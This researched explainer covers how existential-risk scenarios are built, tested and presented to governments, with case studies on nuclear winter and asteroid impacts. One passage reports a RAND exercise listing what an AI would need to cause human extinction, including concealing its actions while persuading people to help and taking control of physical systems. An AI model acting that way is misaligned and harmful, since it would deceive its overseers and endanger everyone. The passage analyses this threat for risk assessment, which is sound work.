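# Presenting existential risk scenarios to policymakers: how feasibility and priority are judged

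## What an existential risk scenario is and how it is judged

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of damage that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the most familiar candidates. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" covers very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. The 1918 influenza, for example, was a global catastrophe from which humanity recovered. It killed 1 to 5% of the world's population, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025).

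People who warn of existential risks usually describe a scenario, meaning a sequence of events that leads to the outcome they fear. A minister or legislator who hears the warning has to decide whether the sequence could really happen. They must then decide separately whether the risk deserves money, time or legislation ahead of other issues.

The academic field behind most of the warnings is young and fairly small. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mention either "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They filtered out unrelated documents, such as a few that used "existential risk" about a patient's illness, and sorted the rest into ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. Output grew from about ten documents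 a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These counts still include papers that mention the terms only in passing, and they leave out the much larger body of relevant work that uses neither phrase. Most of the research comes from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors wrote many of the papers, so a policymaker who finds ten papers in agreement may be reading the views of only a few people.

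### Why permanence matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He distinguished "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones. A world war with conventional weapons, however horrible, counts as endurable for humanity as a whole because people could eventually rebuild.

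Bostrom's later definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development". It covers extinction, as well as futures in which people survive but never regain or develop advanced technology, or develop it but end up with a permanently dismal future. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which introduced the idea to many general readers, similarly defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

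Bostrom illustrates the importance of permanence with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, even though it adds far fewer deaths. In a world of eight billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and extinction adds the remaining 80 million. His reason was that 80 million survivors could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time over that period, at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake.

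Many people would disagree with Parfit. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of public attitudes, describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because it would kill the people alive at the time, so it is not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The dispute over how much future lives should count in a government's budget is about what priority a disaster should get, not whether it could happen.

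The word "potential" is also a problem, because someone has to say what a good future would look like. Bostrom accepts that his concept is partly a value judgement. Cremer and Kemp consider this a serious fault, and in *Democratising Risk* (2024) they object that the dominant definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethics, which most people do not share. Roughly, utilitarians hold that value adds up across lives, transhumanists that technology should transform human beings, and longtermists that the far future should weigh heavily now. Philosophers who accept the general idea still disagree about how to define it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether the definition should be based on lost potential or on a fall in the expected value of the future.

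Disagreement over what counts as an existential risk affects the numbers that reach the public. AI researchers often quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two experts who both say 10% may be worried about quite different outcomes.

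### Building a scenario forwards and backwards

Most scenarios start from a hazard, such as a nuclear war, and work forwards through its consequences: cities burn, smoke rises and blocks sunlight, crops fail, and people starve. This method suits scientists because each can work on the link in the chain they understand. The weak point is usually the end of the chain, where an author may reach several billion deaths and assume the remaining steps to an existential catastrophe. Bostrom identified one such gap. We might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of civilisation, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why they would not.

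In backward construction, analysts start from the outcome and work out what would have to be true for it to occur. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, describes such an exercise in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not societal collapse.

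They looked at three means an AI might use. They ruled out nuclear weapons because the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not directly reach a population this dispersed or irradiate all its farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, with communities that isolated themselves as the obstacle. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, although industrial quantities of far more powerful greenhouse gases could.

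The team concluded from this work that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail unless it met four requirements. The AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while concealing its actions, and keep operating after human society had begun to collapse. This list is more useful to an official than a bare warning because a government could watch for each requirement or try to block it. However, the team considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They also derived the list from three means of killing, so it could miss something about a fourth.

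### Shared weak points and slow disasters

A government that considers scenarios one at a time may fail to see what they have in common. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) therefore breaks each scenario into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate the damage. In its asteroid example, humanity lacks the technology to deflect the object, the impact throws up dust that spreads around the globe, and the dust blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food system.

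A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could also darken the sky and starve people. The three hazards have little else in common, but a way to produce food without much sunlight would help against all of them. Avin and colleagues think such food deserves more attention than it would get if people studied each hazard alone. The third part of the scheme separates scenarios that otherwise look identical. A pandemic that begins because a country neglected veterinary surveillance may spread in the same way as one that begins with a laboratory leak, but the two call for different precautions.

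All of these examples begin with a dramatic event. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published in 2018) objects to this focus. It treats risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, and it becomes a risk when buildings or institutions stand in an earthquake zone (exposure) and would fail in a quake of that size (vulnerability). By the same formula, a modest shock could start the collapse of civilisation if the systems it struck were already fragile. The paper mentions the world's dependence on a few staple crops, centralised electricity grids, public distrust of the authorities and the steady depletion of fish and forests. None of these would kill everyone, but together, over a long time, they might leave humanity unable to survive a shock it could once have withstood.

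The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports a similar idea about AI, the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many gradual harms from AI weaken society until a critical event triggers irreversible collapse.

Slow scenarios probably describe how societies break down better than scenarios built on a single sudden catastrophe. They are harder to test, though, because a critic can't refute them by showing that one step fails, and almost any social problem can be fitted into them. It is also harder to interest people in them. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, compare the usual catastrophe story to the myth of the great flood, with its single disaster and forewarned survivor, and admit that accounts of slow damage are "not such good stories" and will never hold people's attention in the same way.

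### Possible, plausible and probable

A scenario is possible if nothing rules it out. It is plausible if someone can give a credible mechanism for every step, and probable if the evidence suggests it is likely to happen. Testing feasibility means asking whether each step could occur, given what scientists know. A scenario can pass that test and still be very improbable.

Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on the best information they have, and theirs left some room for doubt.

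These words also need to refer to a definite outcome. Nuclear war is plausible by anyone's standard. Climate modellers still dispute whether it would cause years of darkness and famine, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge it unlikely to cause extinction directly. A speaker who moves from "nuclear war could happen" to "nuclear war could end humanity" is making a second claim, which the evidence for the first does not support. In the same review, they found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could by itself wipe out the species, although pandemics are certain to recur.

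Probability is the hardest of the three to establish. Some of the events are so rare that there is little evidence about them, some have never happened, and some depend on several interacting dangers. Researchers then fall back on expert judgement, and their numerical estimates of extinction risk differ enormously. Government planners often settle for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the most severe version of a risk that they still consider plausible enough to prepare for.

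### Three barriers and a formula

Another way to discipline the argument is to split the probability into pieces. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), ask how a disaster starts, how it grows to global scale, and how it reaches everyone or prevents a recovery. Humanity has a defence at each stage: prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction from a given risk over a given period is

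p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineered virus has a 10% chance of causing an outbreak this century, that an outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and that a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of ending in extinction. The total risk, p, is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one of the three factors lowers it to 1 in 10,000. It is therefore useful to compare the costs of halving each factor, while comparing the percentage points removed can mislead. Cutting the chance of an outbreak, c, from 10% to 9% lowers the total risk by only a tenth, but cutting the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, e, from 1%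 to 0.5% halves it, even though the change in percentage points is smaller.

For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is global almost at once and there is little time to respond, so money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids or on securing food for survivors. If all three defences have a fair chance of working and the budget is large enough, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on each, because the cheapest improvements to any one defence soon run out.

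The formula's result is only as reliable as the estimates used in it. Each factor depends on the stage before. For example, a war that destroys governments and trade will also damage the ability to recover, so nobody can estimate e from what a healthy society could do. The factor e usually has the least evidence behind it, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the chance that a collapsed civilisation would never recover as an open question. Still, an author who uses the formula has to state that chance, which a vivid account of the first disaster might otherwise hide.

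### Why governments find these risks hard

Elected politicians serve for a few years at a time. They bear the cost of a precaution now, and if it works they may have nothing to show for it. Avin and colleagues list short-term thinking among the reasons why prevention fails, along with disputes between countries over who should carry the burden. Those disputes are hard to avoid because a country that pays to reduce the risk of extinction also protects countries that pay nothing, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay.

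Policymakers also have no precedent for human extinction. Societies learned to manage fires, floods and epidemics by trial and error, which is impossible with extinction. A politician who raises the subject may also face ridicule. Liu and colleagues mention "Terminator headlines", a reference to the killer-robot films, and count the public's habit of dismissing disaster scenarios as a vulnerability in itself.

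To judge any scenario brought to a government, it helps to ask how its creators built it, how they or their critics tested its feasibility, on what grounds they claimed priority for it, and how they presented it to the people who could act. The RAND team worked backwards from extinction and tested each route with simple arithmetic about warheads, survivors and gases. Vermeer then made a modest claim to priority in a magazine article for general readers. He rejected a halt to AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits, and recommended fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. Most of these would be worth doing even if the extinction scenario were wrong.

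## Nuclear winter: a climate model taken to the public and to governments

Nuclear winter is a long period of cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Vermeer's team at RAND judged the effect too weak to kill everyone. In 1983, when the United States and the Soviet Union together had nearly 50,000 nuclear weapons, five American scientists thought it might kill everyone. Within a year they took the results of a new and fairly simple climate model to a mass-market magazine, a foreign policy journal and the US Congress.

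### From warheads to failed harvests

The group first studied dust rather than smoke. Its best-known member, the astronomer Carl Sagan, described the early work in *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), an article for the popular magazine Parade. He and his colleagues had calculated how much a large volcanic eruption should cool the Earth, generally a fraction of a degree, and their results agreed well with measurements. They then applied the same methods to nuclear war.

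Physics Today credited the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks with the first quantitative treatment, in 1982, of the smoke from a nuclear war. They estimated how much the smoke would dim sunlight if a war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest, and suggested that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke.

The group's own paper, *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), appeared in the journal Science on 23 December. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan wrote it, and people soon called it TTAPS after their initials. They simulated several dozen imaginary wars with linked models of the war itself, the particles it raised, and how sunlight and heat passed through the air.

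Sagan set out the main assumptions for lay readers in the journal Foreign Affairs, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983). In the baseline war, the two sides explode 10,400 warheads with a total force of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT). A fifth of that force falls on cities and industry. Explosions at ground level throw fine dust into the upper atmosphere, while explosions in the air above cities start enormous fires. To estimate the smoke, the group multiplied the area burned by the weight of material burning on it and by the share of that material that rises as smoke:

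- Inner cities: 12,000 km² × 10 g/cm² × 1.1% ≈ 13 million tonnes
- Suburbs: 230,000 km² × 1.5 g/cm² × 3.6% ≈ 124 million tonnes

Sagan thought that about 100 million tonnes of smoke, released more or less at once, would be enough to severely disturb the climate. The two figures add up to 137 million tonnes, not counting forest fires. But nine-tenths of this comes from the suburbs, so halving the suburban estimate would bring the total below his threshold.

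Black smoke absorbs sunlight, warming the air around it and cooling the ground below. How long the cold lasts depends largely on how high the smoke rises. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, it can stay for years. A firestorm, a large fire that draws in air from every side, can lift smoke that high.

In the model, smoke and dust spread around the northern mid-latitudes within one or two weeks. *Nuclear winter* reported average light levels of a few percent of normal for many wars of several thousand megatons. In the baseline case, land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about −20°C after a month and were still below normal when the calculation stopped at 300 days.

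Crops would fail long before temperatures got that low. The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet hard freezes followed in Europe and America in 1816, the "year without a summer". Sagan reported that a fall of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn. People could starve even in countries that were not bombed, because cities held about a week's food on average and countries far from the fighting depended on northern grain. Japan, for example, imported three-quarters of its food.

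The most surprising result came from a much smaller war, in which 1,000 warheads of 0.1 megatons each burn the centres of 100 major cities in NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Together, the warheads carry 100 megatons, or 0.8% of the explosive yield of the world's strategic arsenal. Turco and colleagues estimated that this war would bring months of freezing temperatures to a northern summer. They assumed that 3.3% of the burned material rose as smoke, three times the share they used for inner cities in the baseline war. The result therefore depended on the higher smoke estimate as well as the choice of targets.

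The model was also one-dimensional. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with height but no geography, so winds could not carry warmth from the oceans to the land. Sagan admitted this and thought that air circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30%. He also described effects that could make things worse, such as smoke lingering in dry upper air.

There was much less evidence that famine could lead to extinction. Forty biologists met in April 1983 to consider the climate results and concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". They had good reasons to expect mass starvation, but they did not show how the last survivors would die, including those in the Southern Hemisphere. They established a global catastrophic risk, with extinction as a possible extreme outcome.

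### Sagan's campaign and the threshold

Almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a private meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Sagan's *Parade* article came out in October, just before a two-day public conference in Washington. Both came about two months before the paper in *Science*. In Reason's hostile account of the campaign, *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a person involved in the publicity recalled that even the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters there faced restrictions, ran out of news and came home needing another story.

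In Foreign Affairs, Sagan used the science to propose a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could trigger the climatic catastrophe. The world had around 18,000 strategic warheads, so he called for a cut of more than 90%. He argued that an arsenal below the threshold could still deter an attack.

He gave two reasons for treating this as a priority. The first was the loss of future generations. He calculated that some 500 trillion people were yet to be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at its existing size. The second reason did not depend on concern for the distant future. An attacker would need between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads to destroy the other side's missiles and bases on land. These might start enough fires to bring the cold to the attacker's own country, even if the victim never fired a shot. A surprise attack would then be national suicide. This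 was the better argument for a defence ministry because it concerned the purpose of the weapons.

Sagan also considered alternatives to deep cuts. He thought shelters would be too expensive and would do nothing for neutral countries. Even on optimistic estimates, missile defences might let through 5% of warheads, or 900 out of 18,000, which was within his threshold range. Small warheads that burrow before exploding would start fewer fires, but they would be ideal for a surprise attack.

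The threshold gave politicians a target to negotiate over, but it was also the weakest part of the case because the number depended on where the warheads fell and how much burned. Sagan gave a range and called it crude. He wanted governments to plan for a value below that range. This was a reasonable precaution if they accepted the model, but otherwise it was an enormous demand.

### How Washington and Moscow responded

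American weapons scientists had already reached similar results in private. In August 1983 a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two main nuclear weapons laboratories, studied a war of about 6,300 warheads and 5,300 megatons. They found that smoke could cut sunlight reaching the Northern Hemisphere's surface by 90% or more and cool continental areas by up to 30°C, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). The team listed many uncertainties but described their findings as in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder and a leading supporter of missile defence, looked for ways to refute the theory but still wrote that the possibility "has not been excluded".

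Congress held hearings in 1984 and 1985 and ordered the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, to report on the science and what it meant for policy. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted the basic mechanism. He said that scientists had a broadly correct picture of what might happen but could not predict its size, even roughly. As an example, he cited new estimates of smoke from fires outside cities, which were between 30 and almost 300 times lower than comparable TTAPS estimates, depending on the season.

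He then concluded that existing policy was sound. He argued that the possible climatic effects made it more important to prevent nuclear war, and that the way to prevent it was to keep a strong deterrent, negotiate arms reductions and develop the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Sagan had used the same danger to argue that such a shield would fail. Neither man changed his policy because of the climate results, so it is hard to tell how far the science influenced anyone.

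Civil defence did not change either. Weinberger told Congress that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was responsible for it, considered it impractical to revise its plans until the science improved. That September the agency's spokesman admitted to the Los Angeles Times, in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, that it "has not gone into the long-range implications". In 1986 GAO, the congressional audit office, called nuclear winter a plausible theory with numerous uncertainties and recommended that Congress continue its oversight.

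Weinberger reported that defence spending on nuclear winter research rose from $400,000 in 1983 to $1.5 million in 1985, with $2.5 million planned for 1986. Some scientists nevertheless remembered pressure to keep quiet. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed seven people involved in the nuclear winter debate for *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019). One said that a NASA administrator telephoned the night before a 1982 conference and told him not to present his results. Another said that the Defense Nuclear Agency withdrew a grant because the work "supported nuclear winter theory". These accounts were given more than thirty years later, mostly by people on one side of the argument, but they are compatible with the budget figures, since an administration can fund research on a subject while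 discouraging particular scientists from speaking about it.

Soviet officials publicly treated nuclear winter as proven. Weinberger dismissed Soviet work on it as propaganda and said that a widely publicised Soviet simulation used a borrowed, obsolete American model. The CIA was more careful in a December 1984 assessment, available on the document archive The Black Vault. It knew what Soviet leaders said in public but not what they privately believed.

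The strongest evidence of influence is a remark by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Schoch-Spana and colleagues report that he told Reagan in 1988 that nuclear winter had influenced his decision to pursue disarmament. But a leader in the middle of negotiations has reasons to cite science that supports his position, and his remark does not show how much nuclear winter mattered compared with his other motives. Although the campaign won hearings, official reports and research money, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of the episode, found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

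### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwait fires

The best-known scientific challenge came in 1986 from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two American climate scientists who also published in Foreign Affairs. They used a three-dimensional model, in which winds could bring heat from the oceans and rain could remove smoke. It produced much less cooling than the TTAPS model, and they suggested "nuclear autumn" as a better name. They rejected the apocalyptic conclusions but still expected serious climatic effects.

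Thompson and Schneider had weakened the case for extinction far more than the case for famine, since a cold spell in July can destroy a harvest even if the temperature never falls to −20°C. But "autumn" sounds much less frightening than "winter", and many people heard only that scientists had changed their minds. In 1990 Turco, Toon and their TTAPS colleagues argued in *Climate and Smoke* that corrections to the original calculation had largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed relatively little.

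A mistaken warning soon embarrassed the nuclear winter researchers. In January 1991, when Iraq threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Iraqi forces set more than 600 wells alight. The smoke darkened the Gulf and cooled the area beneath it, but little reached the stratosphere, and the disruption to South Asian farming did not occur. Sagan later acknowledged the error.

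The Kuwait fires were not a proper test of nuclear winter, because separate burning wells do not behave like a city in a firestorm. They did show that a leading expert could be wrong about how high smoke would rise, one of the most important steps in the theory. On the other side, Scouras and colleagues note that observers have seen smoke climb as sunlight heats it, although scientists still understand the process poorly.

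Sagan's fame helped spread the warning but also made it easier to dismiss. An interviewee told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that having Sagan as the face of nuclear winter "automatically made people suspect it". Critics objected that he had gone to Parade before the paper came out in a scientific journal. They also thought the choice of extreme wars was manipulative, and the biologists had lent support to that charge by writing that they used a 10,000-megaton war because they "wished to impress decision-makers".

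Waiting also had drawbacks. Some interviewees thought that scientists' habit of arguing over what they did not know had made the theory look weaker than it was and delayed action. Speaking about nuclear policy seemed "suicidal" to a junior researcher's career, but Sagan could take the risk because he was an established professor with a television audience. Still, he might have lost little by waiting two months for publication in *Science*, and he would have denied his opponents an easy complaint.

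The planetary framing worked better with some audiences than others. One interviewee remembered alarm among delegates at the UN General Assembly in 1989, when countries in the Southern Hemisphere learned that a superpower war could ruin them. Another, from the medical and humanitarian field, thought the public reacted more strongly to the prospect of Boston or New York being destroyed immediately than to that of a later famine, and said that nuclear winter could be "gilding the lily" for people already afraid of nuclear war.

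### Smaller wars and larger famines

Research almost stopped after the Cold War ended. Scouras and colleagues found no major studies between 1994 and 2006. They attribute the gap to fading fear of a superpower war, but also to impractical policy proposals, the mixture of science with politics and the difficulty of settling the uncertainties.

In 2007 Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues revived the subject, using modern climate models and a different scenario, a war between India and Pakistan. In their simulations, weapons totalling little more than one megaton cooled the globe by an average of 1.25°C and cut rainfall and snowfall by 10%, and the cold lasted for years. A large war between the United States and Russia cooled it by 7 to 8°C, and 4°C of cooling remained after a decade. These figures are averages over land and sea, so they look smaller than the inland figures that alarmed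 people in 1983. The cooling also lasted much longer than TTAPS had calculated.

In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged the results for a war between India and Pakistan. They used the same war scenario and climate model as an earlier study by Robock's colleagues, but simulated the fires in detail, and found no nuclear winter. Robock and Toon replied that the simulated fire was unlike the mass fires likely in crowded South Asian cities. The two groups disagree mainly about how much there is to burn and whether a firestorm would form. In a 2020 study by a Livermore team, the smoke rose higher and cooled the Earth more than in the Los Alamos study, but the cooling ended sooner than Robock's colleagues had predicted.

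Other researchers have carried the chain forward to food. In 2022 Xia and colleagues, a group that included Robock and Toon, estimated how many people would have no food by the end of the second year after a war, assuming that international food trade had stopped:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Type of war | People without food |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | Smaller India–Pakistan war | About 255 million |
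| 47 million tonnes | Larger India–Pakistan war | About 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States–Russia war | About 5.3 billion |

These figures shifted the focus of the argument from cold to famine, and governments can compare them with figures for other disasters. But each estimate assumes a certain amount of soot. If the Los Alamos team is right about the fires, a war between India and Pakistan would put far less soot into the stratosphere than the estimates for it assume, and fewer people would starve. The worst case would be the greatest catastrophe in history, but more than two billion people would survive, so it would not by itself cause human extinction.

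Governments paid much less attention to the new studies than to the old ones. Scouras and colleagues found no congressional hearings on them and no visible interest from India or Pakistan. Foundations and disarmament groups provided much of the later funding. Congress did order one new review. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Their committee had access to classified information for part of the work.

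The committee did no modelling itself. It proposed four war scenarios for future researchers to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations, and criticised earlier work for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. It also thought that countries would probably use only about half of their arsenals. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the organisers used the launch to urge researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

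Much of the National Academies committee's advice concerned the same uncertainties that Weinberger had listed forty years earlier: what would burn, how much soot it would make, how high the soot would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. The committee added that uncertainty accumulates at each step, and that human behaviour makes the economic and social effects especially hard to predict. It recommended that government agencies support comparisons of different models. This is sensible scientific advice, but the committee did not say how much cooling or hunger to expect from any of its four war scenarios. An official who wanted a reasonable worst case for planning would still have to choose between competing studies.

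In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia opposed it. The panel's assessment is broader than that of the American committee, which left out radioactive fallout. It is examining radiation, climate, agriculture, health and the world economy, and its final report is due in 2027.

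## Asteroids and particle colliders: a risk that can be counted and one that can only be argued

Asteroid impacts are easier to study than nuclear winter, whose models nobody can check against a real nuclear war. Past impacts have left craters, and astronomers can see many of the asteroids that might cause the next one. The risk that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth, a fear that reached the newspapers in 1999, is much harder to study. There are no past disasters of this kind to count, so the argument for safety depends on a chain of reasoning. The US government set up a programme to search for asteroids, but for the experiment it relied partly on a review by four physicists whom the laboratory's own director had picked.

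### Turning a count into an annual risk

To estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth, astronomers multiply the number of them on nearby orbits by the average chance that any one of them hits in a year. Telescope surveys supply the first figure, after a correction for asteroids they have missed, and the shapes of the orbits supply the second. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) quotes the figures that Farnocchia and Chodas used in 2021 for asteroids wider than about 420 metres:

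3,025 asteroids × 1.66 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per year each ≈ 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per year

That is about one impact every 200,000 years. The newer paper counts about 3,380 such asteroids. It also calculates that about once every 4,620 years, one of them passes as close to Earth as the asteroid Apophis will in 2029. Farnocchia and Chodas put that interval at 7,500 years. The difference is small by the standards of existential risk research.

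Multiplying the yearly chance of an asteroid impact by the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths per year. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, estimate that globally catastrophic impacts happen about once in a million years. If each killed a billion people, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year. An asteroid 10 km wide, like the one that killed off the dinosaurs, hits about once in 100 million years. Even if it killed all eight billion people alive, the average would be only 80 deaths a year. The smaller impact therefore matters more to a government that counts only present lives, although someone who gives great weight to future generations might still worry more about the larger one.

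Comparisons with everyday dangers can make an asteroid impact seem more dangerous to an individual than it is. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, found that an asteroid wider than 140 metres is more likely to hit the Earth than a given person is to be struck by lightning. But most people would survive an impact of that size, so a person's chance of dying in one is much lower than the chance that it happens.

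Asteroids are also easier to plan for because once astronomers have found one and worked out its orbit, they can usually say whether it will hit the Earth in the next century. If they find 90% of the asteroids of a certain size and none is on course to hit, the risk from asteroids of that size falls to about a tenth of what it was, since only the undiscovered 10% still pose a risk. Telescopes can therefore remove most of the uncertainty before anyone has to deflect an asteroid.

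### Telescopes, targets and a test

In 1992 a NASA working group published the Spaceguard report, which Congress had requested. It proposed a network of six telescopes to look mainly for asteroids wider than a kilometre, about the size at which scientists expected an impact to ruin harvests around the world. Two years later, more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. This didn't change the odds of an impact on Earth, but politicians had now seen one happen to another planet.

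In 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, a target the agency reached a few years late. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by then. NEO Surveyor, the space telescope that should speed up the search, will launch no earlier than September 2027.

In 2022 NASA also tested a defence by crashing its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid to alter its course, which shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. Torbet (2026) explains in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* that, with enough warning, even a relatively small push like this could make a very large asteroid miss Earth. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) also include asteroids in the official assessment of catastrophic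 risks that Congress required under a 2022 act.

The astronomers asked for telescopes, and hardly anyone stood to lose by that. It was an easier request than Sagan's, which was for two superpowers to scrap more than 90% of their strategic warheads. Congress could also check progress against a percentage target, which helps explain why the programme survived for decades without a disaster to remind people of it.

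### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers often can't rule out a small chance that a newly discovered asteroid will hit the Earth until they have tracked it for longer. The astronomer Richard Binzel devised the Torino scale to help them explain this risk to the public. It combines an asteroid's chance of impact with the energy it would release, and runs from 0 to 10. His paper, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, recommends always reporting the number with the date of the encounter.

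Nearly all asteroids rate 0 on the Torino scale. A rating of 1 marks a routine discovery, which happens a few times a year. *2024 YR4* (2026) cites 2025 FA22, an asteroid about a hundred metres wide that briefly had a 1 in 8,300 chance of impact. A rating of 10 means a certain collision that may threaten civilisation. Astronomers reworded the scale in 2005 to avoid needless alarm, after five years of what Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, called "frequently controversial warnings".

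The new wording had its biggest test twenty years later, after a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Monitoring centres soon noticed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity.

On 27 January 2025, the odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1% (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning. The last asteroid to rise above level 2 had been Apophis in 2004. That alarm lasted only a few days, until astronomers found Apophis in older images (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024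 YR4*, 2026).

This time the public had to wait longer. The full moon stopped observations for about a week in February, while the odds of impact stood at more than 2%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after and then 0.004%. The European Space Agency (ESA) calculates its own odds, which had peaked at 2.8%. On 25 February, ESA announced a chance of 0.001% and a return to level 0 in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

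A simplified example shows why the odds rose before they fell to zero. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.2 million km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, about 12,700 km wide, covers about 1% of that line. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km with the Earth still on it, and the chance of impact rises to about 3%. Another night's observations shorten the line so much that the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to zero.

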